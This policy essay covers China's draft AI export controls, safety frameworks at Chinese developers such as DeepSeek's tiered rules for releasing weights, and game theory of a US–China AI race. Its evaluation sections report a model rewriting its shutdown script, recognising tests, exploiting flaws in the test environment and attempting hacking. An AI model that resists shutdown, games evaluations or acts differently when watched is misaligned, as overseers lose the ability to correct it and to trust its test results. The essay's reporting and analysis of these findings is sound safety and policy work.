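At a roundtable on open-source AI held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier scheme of a kind legal scholars had discussed for some years. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security could not be openly released, except in limited cases under strict control.

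This was a non-binding discussion among experts, although a court's journal published a summary. It matters mainly because the idea of tiers then spread. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind it to a national audience.

The Commerce Ministry had meanwhile begun its meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which officials from the planning agency also attended. The meetings took place over about a month before Reuters reported on them in early July. Participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some that companies had not yet released. Officials talked about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and about restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said the scope was still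 under discussion and that limits might cover only future models.

OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report, is more specific. It reports that the ministry wanted to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and star start-ups, and that it asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting customers abroad use the models as a service. All this comes from anonymous sources, but the two reports agree on who met and roughly on what they discussed.

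The talks didn't delay the next big release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. The Chinese press celebrated the release, and Science and Technology Daily, in an article on the People's Daily website, called K3 the world's largest open-source model and a new step forward for the country's AI.

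### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It also orders companies to register exports of those same technologies from the day of publication.

The proposal covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. According to the ministry's spokesperson, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, which requires exporters to get permission. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer on an AI site, goes item by item through the annex that contains the numerical thresholds. The table combines its account with the spokesperson's and with Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*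 (2026), from a Party-run newspaper.

| AI technology | What the draft would catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on "core data" | Large models that companies train on China's core data and then offer as a service | Prohibited |
| Malicious code | AI that generates and mutates malicious software | Prohibited |
| State agents | Core technology of agents for key information infrastructure, defence and core government affairs | Prohibited |
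| The largest models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export | Restricted |
| Advanced agents | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps; at least 60 agents working at once; at least 200 tools | Restricted |
| Finding software flaws | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted |
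| Chips | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards | Restricted |
| Information processing | Includes voiceprint recognition | Restricted |

The categories clearly resemble Chen Bing's tiers. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese industry portal, told Global Times that core large models are in the prohibited category and important ones in the restricted category. Everything below the thresholds stays unrestricted, and the ministry says this is the vast majority of AI technology.

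The draft is much less strict than Chen's scheme on open-source releases. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. A new release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the spokesperson says open-sourcing qualifies for automatic licensing, which basically lets companies export as soon as they report. Chen wanted a security assessment at this stage. The same terms apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, to making chips in foreign factories and to joint research with foreign resources. Members of WAICO, China's new international AI organisation, would get further help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

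The draft's model controls do not apply when a company lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or subscription software, or use a lightweight version that runs on their own devices. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, but the company can get an automatic licence if the computers belong to its own overseas cloud. The spokesperson's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. With an API, the weights stay on the company's servers and users receive only the model's answers.

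Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to foreigners, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take over the owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on that date. The company decides whether its technology is on the list, then tells the ministry the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, so companies must tell the ministry about an export but do not need its approval.

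Developers seem to have adapted quickly. On 23 October the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Z.ai had made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The ministry took comments until 15 November. It had published no amended draft by 28 October, and no report of a final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. The registration rule runs until the revised catalogue takes effect, so it is presumably still in force. The ministry is unlikely to drop the draft. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes how the ministry put an earlier revision of the same catalogue into force after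 a consultation. But the October text could still change, and changes to the terms for open-source releases would matter most.

### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 illustrates how the draft would work. A model has to meet only one of the three criteria for the largest models, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above the threshold of 2 trillion. It would therefore be a restricted model regardless of its training compute. An outsider could not easily tell whether Moonshot had reached the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is nearly seven times the largest Chinese training run of 2025. Qwen 3.8 may also be restricted. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese commentary, puts it at 3.5 trillion parameters, but also credits Mythos to OpenAI, so its figures need checking.

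The draft would still not restrict K3 itself, because Moonshot published the weights in July and the controls exclude technology already in the public domain. The exclusion would not cover anything Moonshot kept to itself, such as its training data or unpublished methods.

If Moonshot finishes a successor of the same size after the catalogue takes effect, it could offer the model to foreigners through an API without an export licence, or run it on its own servers in Singapore with an automatic licence. If a bank in Brazil wanted a private copy on its own machines, Moonshot would have to apply for an ordinary licence. But Moonshot could also publish the weights worldwide with an automatic licence. The model would then be in the public domain, and the Brazilian bank could download it.

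So the draft makes it harder to give a powerful model to one known customer than to everyone at once. This is backwards as a safety measure, because Moonshot can check how a bank is likely to use a model but can't do the same for the public. It also looks odd as a way to protect technology, since American laboratories can download whatever Moonshot publishes. Most likely, the ministry wants to keep the benefits of open release while protecting what the weights don't give away. Weights let people use and modify a model, but they don't reveal the training data, the methods, or how engineers kept 10,000 chips working together, and releasing them doesn't hand over the company.

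Two entries could be stricter. A strong general model can write malicious code and look for flaws in software, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work when British and American government testers asked. If officials decided that such a model counts as "malicious code generation technology", Moonshot could not export K3's successor at all, because the easier licence does not apply to technology on the prohibited list. If the entry covers only specialised hacking tools, it will hardly affect open-weight models. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers make clear which reading is correct.

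### What might trigger a clampdown

Webster wrote two months before the draft, after a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. He set out four hypotheses about what might lead Beijing to stop open releases, and why it had not done so yet.

The first is political. An open model might help dissidents evade censorship and organise against the Party. Webster thinks this is an unlikely trigger. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to use the big platforms, which the state watches closely. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights. A dissident could in theory run a model privately, but the best models can require millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large audience would probably leave a trail.

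Webster's second candidate is cyberattacks, which he finds entirely possible. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos could endanger Chinese systems, and if someone used it to cause a disaster abroad, China could face recriminations like those over Covid. Yet he doubts that any particular test score would alarm officials. China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a new model changes the form of that problem more than its size. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. Beijing must judge whether any groups have all three and lack only a better open model, to which Webster answers "maybe and maybe not".

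His third hypothesis concerns biological and chemical weapons. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen, even a harmless one in a laboratory, might frighten the leadership into new controls. Officials could stop short of a ban and require developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or to train models to refuse. Filtering the data suits open-weight models better, because a user who has the weights can train refusals away.

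Fourth, Chinese developers trail American ones by some months, so Chinese officials may expect the Americans to encounter any extraordinary danger first. The officials could then block the next Chinese release or allow it with specific precautions. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on the Americans noticing the danger and telling others in time. It also fails if a published Chinese model already has the dangerous ability and people discover it only later, when the file is on thousands of computers.

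The October draft fits the second hypothesis best. To explain the danger, the spokesperson cites hacking tools and warns of what would happen if "non-state actors" or malicious entities got hold of them. Nothing in the draft looks like a response to dissidents. But the draft also leaves the main route for open release almost untouched, which bears out Webster's expectation that officials would act only when they thought the security risk outweighed the economic benefit.

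### Safety or protection of technology

The ministry puts safety first in its public explanation, saying it wants to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and advance international governance. Some entries support this, because they are hard to explain by commercial motives and cover abilities that any government would want to keep from terrorists. One bans the export of malicious-code technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes another, in the biomedical part, that bans the export of techniques for modifying dangerous microbes and strengthening their traits by growing them repeatedly.

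Most of the AI entries look different. A place in the world's top ten measures how competitive a model is but indicates little about whether it can help make a weapon. A model would no longer meet this criterion once ten others overtook it, even though it had become no safer. The spokesperson also promises to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect an economic asset. One can also defend this on safety grounds, since defenders will have better tools by then, but the ministry doesn't make that argument.

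The draft doesn't require a safety test, so the ministry wouldn't need to know whether a model refuses to design a pathogen or resists being shut down. The catalogue governs only exports, so a company could sell the same model to anyone in China. The catalogue also covers solar cells, where China leads the world. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that the updates help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology, and other Chinese experts in the article spoke of stopping the outflow of core technologies. The July reports about start-ups and foreign buyers also suggest that the aim is to keep technology in China.

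Most of the AI controls are therefore meant to protect technology, and a few reflect concern about hacking. Fear of runaway AI explains very little, despite the spokesperson's line about human control. Open-source releases get generous terms because China wants to keep winning users abroad, and so far this aim has outweighed both protecting technology and preventing hacking.

The mix of motives affects which international rules on open weights China would accept. A government that mainly wants to protect technology will accept a rule that lets each country license its own exports, because it does that already. It will resist a general ban on publishing strong models, since China would lose its main way of reaching foreign users while American companies that sell closed models would be rid of a cheap competitor. Such a government may still choose to stop publishing its best models once they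 are good enough to be worth hiding. This would reduce the danger without a treaty, but nobody could rely on it, because the ministry could reverse the policy for commercial reasons or keep supplying favoured partners. The draft already favours some partners by giving WAICO members easier terms. A safety rule would treat a model that can design pathogens as equally dangerous in the hands of a friendly country, which might lose it.

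If fear of misuse grows, a narrower agreement becomes possible. Governments could agree that developers must test the largest models for a short list of abilities, such as breaking into critical infrastructure or helping to make pathogens, and must not publish the weights of any model that fails. China would have a selfish reason to want this, because an American company could also publish a dangerous model, and Chinese hospitals and power stations would be as exposed to it as any others. The October announcement already provides some of the necessary administration by setting size thresholds and creating a register of releases. To turn it into a safety rule, the ministry would have to make the licence for an open release depend on a test result, rather than on little more than filling in a form, as it does now.

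## Safety practice at Chinese AI developers and research institutes

On 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its internal policy on "systemic risk", DeepSeek promised to test its models for catastrophic risks before it publishes their weights. Neither China's current rules nor the draft export controls require it to do this.

### How DeepSeek grades a model

DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Xi's use of "loss of control" in Shanghai was ambiguous, but DeepSeek defines it as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). The definition includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals or seek power. This is very close to what foreign safety researchers mean by the term.

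For each kind of risk, DeepSeek's testers determine what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that they assess tendency separately because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so.

The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with a downloaded model, so DeepSeek approves hosted service and weight release separately. Before it publishes a model's weights, it repeats the tests in all four areas with the server filters off.

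Guardrails can make a large difference. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, includes tests of whether a model lets people shut it down. The DeepSeek model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

DeepSeek then compares the new model's level in a risk area, *c*, with *O*, the level of the strongest model that anyone can download, and *F*, the level of the leading closed models. The table shows the three tiers as 刘 and 程 (2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*) describe them.

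| Tier | Level in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *c* < *O* | The model passes the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | *O* ≤ *c* < *F* | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | *c* ≥ *F* | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

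In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek staff judge how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome the company considers unacceptable. The company's risk estimates cover how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to the danger, both by itself and cumulatively.

DeepSeek grades each risk area separately and ignores overall rankings. This is sensible, since a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best in the world at biology.

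It is also reasonable to compare models with their rivals, because criminals who can already download a stronger model gain little from a weaker one. But *O* rises whenever any company publishes a better model. If Moonshot released a model that could help design a pathogen, a DeepSeek model that was slightly worse at biology would be L1 in that area and would need no red-line analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai, warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable.

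V4 Pro 0813 shows how lenient the first tier could be. Concordia AI tested it in several areas and found it less dangerous than the best open-weight models in all of them, so it would probably be rated L1 in every area. It would have to pass the ordinary evaluation, but the ethics committee would not need to approve it, despite the results on shutdown. The L3 rule will seldom apply while DeepSeek trails the leading American companies.

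### What can stop a release

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

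DeepSeek commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. When it releases a model, it must publish a model card (a standard description of the model) that confirms the evaluation, summarises the results and gives reasons for the decision.

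Outsiders still have to take much on trust, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. They may learn that a margin exists but not how wide it is.

### The Shanghai framework and its red lines

DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2026. In the framework, red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is approaching one. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents it as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's, under which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable.

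*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of a biological red line in version 1.0 of the framework, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework prescribed standard biology tests to check for this. These tests measure how much a model knows, but someone still has to decide what score amounts to lowering a barrier. Version 2.0 has red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

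The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may deploy green models with standard precautions. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and authorisation, and red models call for extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development. For yellow models, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model, none of which a developer can do once the weights are public.

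In a framework written in November 2026, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They say developers should weigh four factors together: where people will use the model (*E*), who might misuse it (*T*), what it makes possible (*C*), and how well society can withstand the harm (*R*). The model crosses the threshold when *E*, *T* and *C* together exceed what *R* can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend making one overall judgment instead of testing each factor separately. They also accept that the same model could be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another. This is a problem for open-weight models because a developer can't limit published weights to the countries that could withstand the harm.

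Their testing standard is stricter than DeepSeek's. They want developers to measure what a well-resourced group could get a model to do by training it further. DeepSeek's test, as Chinese reporters describe it, only removes the filters on the server. A model could pass that test because it still refused dangerous requests, even though someone could later train it to stop refusing.

The November framework is also weaker than DeepSeek's policy because it leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. But in Concordia AI's shutdown test, published the same month, the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often when run without guardrails, which downloaded copies also lack. This one test is not substantial evidence, though it is a reason to reconsider the exclusion.

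Z.ai has already tried staged release, one of the framework's recommendations. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, it gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and the weights were public by 22 October. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare. It is also the best evidence so far that a Chinese developer will delay an open release for safety reasons, although a few months of paid access before the free download would also have suited Z.ai commercially.

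### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China's nearest counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association can represent Chinese experts abroad and bring them together at home, but it has no legal power to demand a model from a developer or block a release.

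Research institutes do the testing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated Chinese and foreign models in seven risk areas for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people. Those models are now far out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. In the same month the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners released their own set of tests for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

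Some of these concerns now appear in official guidance. In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. It also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

### What outside testers found

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro 0813, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, as well as how well the safeguards withstood deliberate attack. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Overall, it found V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous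 than the best open and closed models in all five areas and much safer than its predecessor. The model was still vulnerable to people who set out to defeat its safeguards, especially when it ran without guardrails.

The shutdown figures need some caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and might behave differently in real use. It also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Both behaviours make scores harder to interpret, and testers of American models have the same difficulty.

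The evaluation was also limited because Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not examine its internals. Tse and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the DeepSeek evaluation, say that audits of open-weight systems need full access to the weights. By that standard, the evaluation doesn't establish how dangerous V4 Pro 0813 could become after retraining. The evaluation also appeared in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name.

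The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 at a better time, before the weights were public. But they looked only at hacking, and Moonshot published the weights even though K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

### Chinese and American companies compared

On this evidence, leading Chinese models are less dangerous than American ones mainly because they are less capable, and their safeguards are no better. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813, with guardrails on, was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but did not extend that finding to closed models. It also cautioned that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy.

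American companies adopted written policies earlier. Anthropic published its first in 2023, three years before DeepSeek. The bigger difference now is how early in a model's development a company is prepared to stop. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The remedies DeepSeek lists apply to the release of a model's weights, which would be too late if the model had already escaped during training or internal use.

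American companies with closed models also have an easier task because they can still correct their safeguards after release. In a fair comparison, DeepSeek's pre-release tests would have to meet a higher standard than a closed developer's, and DeepSeek's policy does not yet clearly meet it.

### Whether this is enough for shared standards

Chinese and foreign practice already overlap a good deal. DeepSeek's four headings are nearly the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. The code also uses the term "systemic risk". Tse and colleagues note that it requires developers of open models with such risks to evaluate and adversarially test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. DeepSeek may well have had European customers and regulators in mind.

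Developers in China, Europe and the United States have enough in common to agree on shared tests. They could check for the same dangers, test open-weight models without guardrails and after hostile retraining, and publish a summary in a common format. Shared thresholds are much further off. A treaty would need to define a level of danger that stays the same from year to year, but DeepSeek's tiers change with the market, and the Shanghai framework's red lines depend on judgments that experts in two countries could easily disagree on.

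刘 doubts that companies will keep their promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest, and DeepSeek's arrangements give some reason for that doubt. Its own managers and product staff sit on the committee that approves releases. The firm it pays for outside evaluation helped write the red lines it uses. No law punishes DeepSeek for ignoring its policy. American companies' voluntary commitments have similar weaknesses.

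With open weights, anyone with enough hardware can download the model, repeat the tests and compare the results with DeepSeek's model card, which nobody can do with a closed model. A company that lied about its results would therefore run a real risk of exposure. But the weights would already be public by then, so such checks do more to keep the next release credible than to protect people from the current one.

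Competition could weaken the policy even if DeepSeek follows it. A model that beat every open rival at hacking would need the committee's approval, and DeepSeek could lose users if the release were delayed. If Moonshot or Alibaba then published a model that was better at hacking, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 for hacking, and the company could release it under the ordinary rules.

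## Whether competition in AI is zero-sum

A company that delays a risky model can lose users to rivals that release theirs. Governments face a larger version of this problem if they believe AI is a race one power must win. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. If AI were such a contest, the United States and China would have nothing to negotiate about, because any term of an agreement that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount.

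### Who thinks AI is a race

The case for racing usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly everything. It assumes that the first country to build such AI would gain an irreversible lead, and that the rival's victory would be intolerable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, a term that the forum essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* traces to his 2014 book.

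Politicians in both American parties describe AI as a race that the US must win. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. His government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the statement that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said the US must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Company leaders make similar arguments. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam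 Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first.

American officials have meant different things by winning. Officials under President Biden wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that the world ran on American technology. That is a contest for customers, and both countries can profit from a growing market even if only one can have the larger share. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has also let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange choice if it believed it was in a race for survival.

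Talk of competition in AI is common in Beijing, but it mostly lacks a defined endpoint. A 2017 state plan aimed for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and the October 2026 draft export controls would restrict models that rank in the world's top ten. Chinese officials evidently regard strong AI as an asset to develop and protect. But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), published in the state-run Global Times, treated the idea as the latest example of American anxiety about China.

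### The race as a product of belief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a US–China race for dominance was "a fiction" at the start and in important ways still is. There can be no race unless both sides are trying to win, he wrote, but almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, and many of them profit from it. In his view, the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length.

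There is decent evidence that AI companies and their investors helped spread the story of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

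Lobbyists can exaggerate a real threat, however, so these episodes don't settle whether China is a serious competitor. "Fiction" is too strong a word for the ordinary rivalry of 2026, when the best Chinese models trail American ones by months and each government fears the other's hacking tools. The word better fits the idea that both governments are racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh was disputing.

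His more important claim is that the belief can make itself true. If American officials think China is racing, they speed up, and Chinese officials who see this have reason to speed up too. Essays collected by Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also argue that the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. In a small example from Transformer, a Chinese participant at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the Action Plan, released just before the conference, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

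### Three models of mistrust

Game theory helps separate the reasons two states might race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Trust doesn't help, because a player who was certain the other would cooperate would still defect.

Rousseau's stag hunt is more hopeful. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but any one of them could leave to catch a hare alone, which is a poorer meal. Each prefers the stag if the others stay, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence race is a trust dilemma of this kind, because anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for must also think that the race could cause a major war or a loss of control.

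The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to explain why states that are content with the world as it is can still fail to cooperate. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that no authority above states enforces their promises, so a policy that pays off if others cooperate may bring disaster if they don't. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and two governments that want only security can drive each other into an arms race. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, outsiders have trouble telling them apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country patch its own systems or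 break into someone else's, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

### A worked example

Suppose that the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing. The payoffs are illustrative. If both choose restraint, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 0. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 100, whichever country starts it. The probability of catastrophe is zero if neither races, *q* if one does and 2*q* if both do. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

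| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | −10 − 100*q*, 10 − 100*q* |
| **US races** | 10 − 100*q*, −10 − 100*q* | −200*q*, −200*q* |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 6 from restraint and 10 − 100*q* from racing, so racing is better only when *q* is below 4 percent. If China races, the United States gets −10 − 100*q* from restraint and −200*q* from racing, so racing is better when *q* is below 10 percent. The same calculation applies to China.

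When *q* is below 4 percent, racing is the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *q* = 2 percent, both countries race and get −4 each, when they could have had 6 each.

Between 4 and 10 percent, the game is a stag hunt, in which joint restraint and joint racing are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone. Above 10 percent, each country would hold back even if the other did not.

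In the middle range the outcome depends on trust. At *q* = 6 percent, restraint gives a country 6 if the other restrains and −16 if it races, while racing gives 4 and −12. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is at least as good when

6*p* − 16(1 − *p*) ≥ 4*p* − 12(1 − *p*)

which works out as *p* ≥ 2/3. Each country therefore holds back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is at least two in three. At *q* = 9 percent one chance in six is enough. Fear of catastrophe can partly make up for a lack of trust, although better ways to check on the other side would help as well.

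The numbers also illustrate Jervis's argument that states cooperate more readily when they lose less by being exploited and gain less by exploiting others. If a country lost only 5 when it alone held back, restraint would dominate above 5 percent instead of 10 percent. If racing alone earned 8 instead of 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 2 percent.

### When the rival's loss counts as a gain

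The analysis so far assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff. Many realist scholars, who think states care above all about power and survival, say that governments also care about relative gains, meaning who gains more, because a partner may later use its advantage against them in a war.

Suppose each country subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Joint restraint is then worth 6 − 3 = 3 to each country. Racing alone is worth 15 − 50*q*, because half of the rival's losses now count as a gain, which also halves the catastrophe term. Racing now dominates until *q* reaches 24 percent, and restraint dominates only above 30 percent.

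| Share of the rival's payoff that each side subtracts | Racing dominates | Restraint dominates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 4% | Above 10% |
| One fifth | Below 9% | Above 15% |
| Half | Below 24% | Above 30% |
| All | Always | Never |

If each country subtracts its rival's full payoff from its own, the shared loss from catastrophe cancels out, so the probability of catastrophe no longer affects the calculation. Racing alone is worth 20, restraining alone is worth −20, and making the same choice as the rival is worth 0. Each country therefore races even at *q* = 50 percent, where joint racing makes catastrophe certain.

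A strictly zero-sum view therefore assumes that a government is indifferent between both countries prospering and both being destroyed. Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing believes this, but a government with a partly zero-sum view can still act as if it held the strict one. Since 2*q* cannot exceed 100 percent, a country that subtracts more than about 70 percent of its rival's payoff from its own will race at any possible level of danger.

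A government that cares only about its own people may behave the same way if it thinks that losing would be as bad as the catastrophe. If the payoffs for racing alone were 100 and −100, racing would dominate at every possible *q*, even with no relative gains in the calculation. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

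The difference matters because evidence can change an estimate of the prize more easily than a wish to be ahead. Arbel and Tokson dispute the prize, arguing that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without revealing much about its methods, and DeepSeek had a competing model four months later. A lasting victory would require the winner to use its temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable the loser. Few advocates of racing spell out such a war plan. Rendall and colleagues also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear deterrents.

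This case is weakest for AI that improves itself. If each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could become decisive before any rival caught up. Arbel and Tokson reply that this requires exponential returns, and that chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think the importance of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of such a cycle. How much the winner would gain is uncertain, so a negotiator can't assume that the other side's hawks are just confused.

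### Published race models

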